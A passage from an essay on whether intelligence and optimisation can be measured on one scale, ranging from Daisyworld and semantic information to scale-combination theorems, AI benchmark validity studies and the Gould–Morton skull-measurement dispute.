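| 78% | 67% of ground | 0% | 26°C | 5°C |
| 100% | 34% | 34% | 23°C | 23°C |
| 144% | 0% | 67% | 19°C | 51°C |

As the star brightens, the planet would warm by 46°C without daisies, but with them it cools by 7°C, which we would not expect from a thermostat set to 22.5°C. Nothing in the model represents a target temperature for the planet or compares the planet's temperature with one. The stability is a side effect of daisies competing for ground, though it makes Daisyworld an optimising system in Flint's sense.

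Daisyworld therefore shows that a planet can regulate itself without a purpose. It doesn't show that the Earth does so, because Watson and Lovelock built the model so that whatever warms a daisy also warms the planet. A real organism's effect on the planet need not match its effect on itself. If black daisies warmed themselves but released a gas that strongly cooled the planet, for example, their spread in cold weather would make the cold worse. The model also includes no learning, so the daisies would respond to a brightening star in the same way however many times it had brightened before.

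### Selection without reproduction

Natural selection explains how organisms came to regulate their own temperature, but planets don't reproduce. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins objected that the Earth as a whole could have been adapted by selection only if the Earth had competed with other planets. He also doubted that organisms would work for the planet's benefit, because a plant that used energy to make oxygen for others would lose out to one that saved that energy. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle had made similar objections in 1981.

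Doolittle later came to think that persistence might have some of the effects of selection. Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and on 100 of them it happens to stabilise the climate. Every hundred million years, of the planets that still have life, 1% of the stable ones and half of the others lose it. After a billion years, life survives on about 90 of the stable planets and on about one of the other 900. Nearly all the planets that still have life now regulate themselves, though none of them has reproduced.

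This explains why life that has lasted a long time is likely to have stabilising effects, but not how those effects arose. It also makes Earth's history weaker evidence for Gaia. People could only have evolved on a planet where life had lasted a very long time, so we would find ourselves on one whether life had regulated the planet or had just been lucky.

Persistence can explain more if biospheres change as they persist. A biosphere that survives a disaster may keep the species and chemical cycles that helped it recover, and so have a better chance of surviving the next one. That would be a little like learning, but slower than ordinary natural selection, because each planet has only one biosphere at a time.

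### Scrambling what a system knows

If persistence is what matters, we might measure how much a system's knowledge helps it persist. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its surroundings and needs in order to keep existing.

To measure it, a tester first decides what counts as the system and its surroundings, and how long to follow them. The tester then scrambles the correlations between the two, for example by moving each system to surroundings chosen at random, and measures how much this reduces the system's ability to persist.

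Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many are still intact a year later, so any information a rock carries about its field does almost nothing to keep it intact. A hurricane is more active, but it will also last about as well for the next hour if we move it to another patch of warm ocean with cool air above. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to a strange forest, because it can't find its food there. Its knowledge of its own forest therefore helps it survive.

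The tester scrambles only part of the information to find out how much of it matters. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares, and food is equally likely to be on any of them. The agent knows which square has the food, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat food on its own square or either adjacent one, so it doesn't need to tell the middle three squares apart. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so knowing which is true takes 1.37 bits. The agent would survive just as well without the other 0.95 bits.

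A system with a high score is not necessarily good at surviving. Suppose one bird depends on hidden food and another can find food in any forest. Moving them to another forest harms only the first, so only the first has valuable information at the start, though the second seems more capable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have another measure, for information that a system acquires over time, which could give the second bird some credit. They also describe a case where information does harm, in which a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. This information has negative value, but it still counts towards the number of bits because scrambling it changes how long the bacterium survives.

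### Is persistence a goal?

A tester who ranks survival above destruction has chosen a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist decides how to measure persistence. They mainly use low entropy, meaning the system stays within a narrow range of states. But they point out that this measure might count a person who turned into a rhinoceros as having persisted, because humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy.

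They defend persistence as more universal than other goals, because it applies to a rock, a city or a galaxy, and a system usually has to survive to achieve anything else. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023) goes further and treats survival as a standard that comes from within the system, measured by how long a simulated forager can expect to live. The modellers still had to choose lifespan rather than, say, the number of offspring.

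Survival is probably the least arbitrary goal a tester could choose for a living thing, but living things don't always pursue it. A Pacific salmon finds its way back to the river where it hatched, breeds there and dies. If a test measured only survival, the salmon would do better by failing to find the river.

### Has anyone measured it for a biosphere?

Nobody appears to have calculated semantic information for a real biosphere. Sowinski and colleagues came closest, using a version of Daisyworld in which the star flickers. They treated the two daisy populations as the system and the temperature and starlight as its surroundings, which is one of 14 ways to divide the model's four variables between the two. They measured persistence by how much of the habitable ground the daisies covered.

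The daisies covered much more ground when they were strongly correlated with their surroundings. Coverage rose sharply at about 2.5 bits of correlation and again at about 3.5 bits, though the exact numbers depend on how the researchers grouped their data. The researchers suggest that a biosphere might need the higher amount to get started and the lower amount to keep going.

But Sowinski and colleagues left out the scrambling because testing every possible intervention would have taken too much computation, so they don't claim to have found a true threshold for semantic information. The omission matters because daisies change the planet's temperature. The number of daisies would therefore be correlated with the temperature even if the correlation did nothing to keep them alive.

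Scrambling would be even harder for the Earth, because we would need to move biospheres between planets and we know of only one. A computer model could swap periods instead, for example by putting today's plants and animals in the air of 3 billion years ago, which had almost no oxygen. The animals would die but many microbes would live, so the tester would have to decide how much of the biosphere must survive for it to count as having persisted.

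### What a planetary score would need

A critic writing in *Inference* asks whether jungles are more intelligent than savannahs, and whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without. The critic argues that life has so many ways of surviving that putting them all on one scale is an "unhelpful impoverishment". The critic also doubts that a mature technosphere would be the permanent final stage of a civilisation, since mature organisms grow old and die, and species die out or evolve into others.

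The objection to a single scale seems right about the bar chart, which combines five very different properties. It is weaker against a score for one stated ability. We could reasonably compare how quickly a jungle and a savannah recover from drought without claiming that either is more intelligent.

A general score for planets would be much harder to justify. We would need to compare many planets to find a common factor like g, or to say that one was above average. Telescopes may eventually find other inhabited planets, but these won't necessarily be typical. Frank and colleagues cite calculations suggesting that any civilisation we detect is likely to be older than ours, because longer-lived civilisations are easier to find. Planets whose civilisations soon destroyed themselves would mostly be missing from the sample.

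The score would also need a baseline without life. Mars and Venus differ from Earth in size, distance from the sun and much else, so they are poor substitutes for a lifeless Earth, and we would have to rely on models. In the Daisyworld model, we can remove the daisies. If every level of starlight between the extremes in the table is equally likely, the bare planet has about a 14% chance of being between 19°C and 26°C. The daisies keep it within that band at every level of starlight in that range. If only temperatures in the band count as success, and all count equally, the daisies have −log₂ 0.14, or about 2.8 bits, of optimisation power.

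That calculation works because we decided which temperatures were good. The daisies all grow best at the same temperature, but organisms on Earth need different conditions. When cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, they made animals possible but poisoned many of the microbes that had evolved without it. A tester could rank planets by how much life they have, how varied it is or how long it lasts, and the rankings might differ. A planet with a single, very hardy species of bacterium could rank highest for duration and lowest for variety.

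## Objections to a single scale of intelligence

Ranking people or machines by intelligence is difficult because a system can do well by one standard and badly by another. Critics of a single scale make at least four claims. Some say that intelligence is not one thing, or that different abilities can't be combined into one number. Others say that existing tests don't measure what their designers intended, or that any scale of intelligence reflects somebody's values. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

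### Is there one thing to measure?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* describes two views that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Realists believe that a single computational process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that ranking them on one scale is impossible or meaningless.

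Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far they have walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people both solve the problem of finding a good route under uncertainty, and differ only in how. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the observer, and that the ant is just doing what happened to work for its ancestors.

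However, a ranking doesn't require a shared process. We can time a horse and a car over the same mile, though they move in different ways. Pluralists could rightly object that somebody had to choose the mile, but this shows only that a ranking depends on the test.

One problem with pluralism is that if every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then so does every surviving species, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Some positions fall between pluralism and a single scale. For example, a researcher might believe in a universal process but test one ability at a time because nobody yet has a practical test for that process.

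The philosopher Tim Crane says in Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. He thinks that calling an action intelligent is a way of evaluating it, like calling it moral or rational. We apply the word to things as different as solving equations and dealing well with people, and its meaning depends on the context. Crane accepts that we can study people's cognitive capacities, but he denies that people, machines and animals belong on one scale.

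Crane may well be right that the concept of intelligence is evaluative, but this doesn't rule out a scale. "Good at chess" is also an evaluation, and chess ratings rank players successfully because the rules of chess determine who has won. Thinking in general has no such rules, so his argument works better as a demand that testers state their standard.

Realists can point out that intelligence tests predict things outside the test. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, totaling about 105,000 pupils, and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. The correlation with job performance is more disputed. An influential review in 1998 estimated it at 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022.

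There is some similar evidence for machines. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and tried to predict which questions each model would get right. For pairs of benchmarks, they compared predictions from a single ability score shared by both with predictions from a separate score for each. When one benchmark tested knowledge and the other tested reasoning, separate scores improved predictions by only 0.011 on average, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other penalised refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect large differences.

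A test that predicts well must measure something, and its predictive success is a good reason to use its scale. But that success is only weak evidence that the test measures a single underlying process. A country's average income predicts its life expectancy, though the income comes from farms, factories and shops that have little in common. Likewise, under the rival explanations of g, a total of many separate abilities could predict school grades.

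### Combining different abilities

Suppose one test counts how many digits a system can remember, and another records the hardest level of puzzle it can solve. The levels only rank the puzzles by difficulty, so the designers could have numbered them 2, 4, 6 instead of 1, 2, 3.

| System | Digits | Puzzle level | Total | Total with levels renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
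| C | 10 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

Renumbering the levels puts B ahead of A, though neither system has changed. C is better than both on both tests, so it stays first under any numbering that gives harder puzzles higher numbers.

The puzzle levels form an *ordinal* scale, on which only the order is meaningful. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

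Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining such scales. Suppose we want to rank three or more things on several dimensions. The dimensions fall into at least two groups, each with one of these types of scale, and we can't compare scores from different groups. Some of the theorem's conditions are close to Arrow's, with dimensions in place of people. For example, a thing that scores higher on every dimension must rank higher, and no group of dimensions may determine the whole ranking by itself. No ranking rule can meet those conditions as well as these:

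- Things with the same score on every dimension tie.
- If one thing ranks above another, it still does after any small enough change in their scores.
- Converting the scores in any group to an equivalent scale makes no difference to the ranking.

The example shows roughly why. A leads B by four digits on one test but trails by three levels on the other. We can make either lead look as large or as small as we like by converting one scale but not the other. A rule whose ranking is unaffected by such conversions therefore can't weigh the two leads against each other, and has to rank A and B by one of the tests alone.

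If we multiply the scores instead of adding them, the ranking still depends on where the puzzle levels start, because the levels have no true zero. With the original numbers, B beats A by 5 × 6 = 30 to 9 × 3 = 27. If the levels started at 101 instead of 1, A would beat B by 9 × 103 = 927 to 5 × 106 = 530. Multiplying would solve the problem if both scales had a true zero and no negative values, because doubling the levels would then double every product and leave the ranking unchanged.

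Hedden and Nebel think the theorem's condition about converting scores is mistaken. Suppose two people measure some boxes, and all of one person's numbers are twice the other's. They may disagree about how big the boxes are, or one may be using inches and the other half-inches. We can't tell which from numbers without units. If we keep the units, changing the scale doesn't change the ranking. For example, if a puzzle level is worth one digit and we double the numbers on the levels, two of the new points are worth one digit, and A still leads. But the condition also requires the ranking to stay the same when every system actually solves puzzles twice as far up the scale, and Hedden and Nebel see no general reason to accept that.

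This convincingly answers the theorem, but someone still has to decide how many digits a puzzle level is worth. Hedden and Nebel don't defend a particular way of combining dimensions, and they suspect that different concepts need different methods.

IQ tests put scores from different tasks on a common scale by dividing each score by its spread in a reference population. Suppose A leads B by 4 digits on a memory test, and B leads A by 3 levels on a puzzle test. If the spread were 2 digits and 1 level, A's lead would count for 2 and B's for 3, so B would rank first. If the spread in puzzle scores were 4 levels instead, B's lead would count for only 0.75 and A would rank first. The tester's choice of population therefore determines how much each task counts.

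We could instead settle for a partial order, as Yudkowsky thought he might have to, and rank one system above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. C would then rank above A and B, but A and B would have no ranking relative to each other. Hedden and Nebel find this less promising because they think comparisons such as "better" always allow a complete ranking. But no change of scale can affect a partial order of this kind.

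A partial order is much more informative when abilities are positively correlated, whatever causes the correlation. Suppose we compare two systems chosen at random on ten abilities, and the scores are jointly normally distributed. If the abilities are uncorrelated, one system will lead on all ten in an average of 1 in 512 comparisons. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, one system will lead on all ten in 2 out of 11 comparisons, or about 18%.

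A tester could also publish an *ability profile*, with a separate score for each ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) treats the level of intelligence and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A profile shows both level and generality, at least one of which is lost in a single number.

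Profiles of separate scores are probably what most people choosing an AI model need, but they still involve some aggregation. A score for memory, for example, combines remembering faces, numbers and stories. Anyone who has to pick one model must also weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, though they can use weights that suit their own purposes.

### Do tests measure what they are meant to?

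A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Because we can't observe reasoning directly, testers have to validate a reasoning test indirectly. They can check whether its questions cover every important part of reasoning and whether its scores predict later performance. The scores should also correlate strongly with other reasoning tests and less strongly with tests of something else.

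In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no benchmark could test general ability. They compared benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. After several rooms of oddly sorted objects, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Researchers at the time treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress, although both covered a small and somewhat arbitrary part of what people do with images and language. Raji and colleagues preferred tests of specific, well-defined tasks. AI models have become much more general since then, but a finite test can still only sample what they can do.

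In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well researchers justify their benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, and selected 445 that introduced language model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the selected papers.

About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of the papers, 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also warn about borrowing questions from exams that ban calculators, because the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score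 on these questions may be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

These are failures to show that a benchmark is valid, but some of the benchmarks may be valid anyway. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

Desai and colleagues looked for problems in the benchmark scores themselves. One question in a benchmark for social bias says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on this benchmark correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Across benchmarks, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did (coefficients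 of 0.275 and 0.138).

This overlap between tests is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure one specific ability, but less clearly a problem for a general scale, because realists would expect tests of different abilities to rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dimension of general ability may explain much of the overlap, and they did not remove its effect. But the influence of format suggests that some of what looks like general ability may be skill at a particular kind of test.

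Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), who drew the distinction between realists and pluralists, argue in *On the Measure of a Model* for measuring generality instead of intelligence. They note that models with high scores on the ARC puzzles don't necessarily do well on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to use ARC scores to predict popularity, though popularity isn't an obvious measure of ability either.

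One definition of generality is a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. It has the advantage of not assuming that intelligence is a hidden property of the model. But the tester still has to choose the distribution, as with universal intelligence.

One argument for generality imagines three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who optimises for all three games succeeds, while the one who prepares only for handball and badminton fails at polo. This seems to show mainly that it helps to know in advance which games the robot will have to play.

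Because an average doesn't show whether a system fails easy tasks or hard ones, Dhar and colleagues also borrow the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues, which is 1 divided by the spread. But their formula for the spread is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks the system solves at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. If a system solves everything up to difficulty L and nothing harder, S² is L³/12. A system that solves everything up to 1 has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to 10 has a generality of 0.11. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, but its generality score is about a thirtieth as high. Under the original metric, both systems have infinite generality and capability is a separate measure, which makes more sense.

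### Values and the history of testing

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that scientists' prejudices had often distorted their measurements of intelligence. One of his main examples was Samuel Morton, a 19th-century doctor in Philadelphia who measured the volumes of hundreds of skulls. *The fault in his seeds* (2018) describes how people used such measurements to rank races by intelligence and justify slavery.

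Morton first measured the skulls by filling them with seed, but later switched to lead shot, which gave more consistent results. Gould noticed that the switch raised the average for African skulls more than for white ones. He suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed more tightly into the skulls he expected to be large.

Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured nearly half of Morton's skulls, found his figures mostly accurate, and concluded that he had not manipulated his data. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, defended Gould's accusation. They argued that Gould's evidence was the difference between the seed and shot measurements, and that he had never disputed the accuracy of the shot measurements.

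*The fault in his seeds* then analysed Morton's rediscovered notes and found no support for Gould's claim that the measurements were biased. But it also points out that the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had obtained similar figures and used them to argue for racial equality and the abolition of slavery. Gould was probably wrong that Morton's measurements were biased, but right that prejudice affected Morton's conclusions.

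Gould also criticised the Army Beta, a test that the US Army gave in the First World War to recruits who couldn't read English. Recruits had to complete pictures, such as one of a tennis court without a net, which would be hard for someone who had never seen tennis. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (2019) accuses him of misrepresenting the test, and concludes that it was well designed for its time and measured intelligence to some extent. Both conclusions could be true of the test as a whole even if the tennis question was unfair to many recruits.

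The objection from values has support beyond Gould's examples. Cave, in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), argues that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify some groups' power over others, including under patriarchy and colonialism, and that this history still influences debates about AI. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, in *Making Intelligence* (2022), argue that designers of AI benchmarks, like designers of IQ tests, can't avoid value judgements about which abilities matter. They think a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable, and want designers to document their values instead.

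Critics of a single scale are right that choosing which abilities to test involves values, but that doesn't by itself make the resulting score meaningless. When Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet intelligence test in 1937, they dropped some items on which boys and girls scored very differently because they thought these were probably unfair. Although this was partly a judgement about fairness, the revised test could still predict how well children would do at school. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes values in science as either a blessing or a curse, since they can serve justice but can also go unnoticed in a method and gain authority from it.

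Evidence that people used a measure for bad ends does not show that it measures nothing. A government can use an accurate census to find people it wants to persecute. A measure can also be worthless without doing any harm. Morton's skull volumes were real quantities, but they did not show how intelligent anyone was, and even a perfect measure of intelligence would not have justified slavery.

The history gives us a reason to check for bias. If a test underestimates one group's ability, members of that group should later do better than their scores predict. This check is useful when the later results are fair. But if a test and an employer's ratings are both biased against the same people, the ratings may match the test scores, and the test will look accurate.
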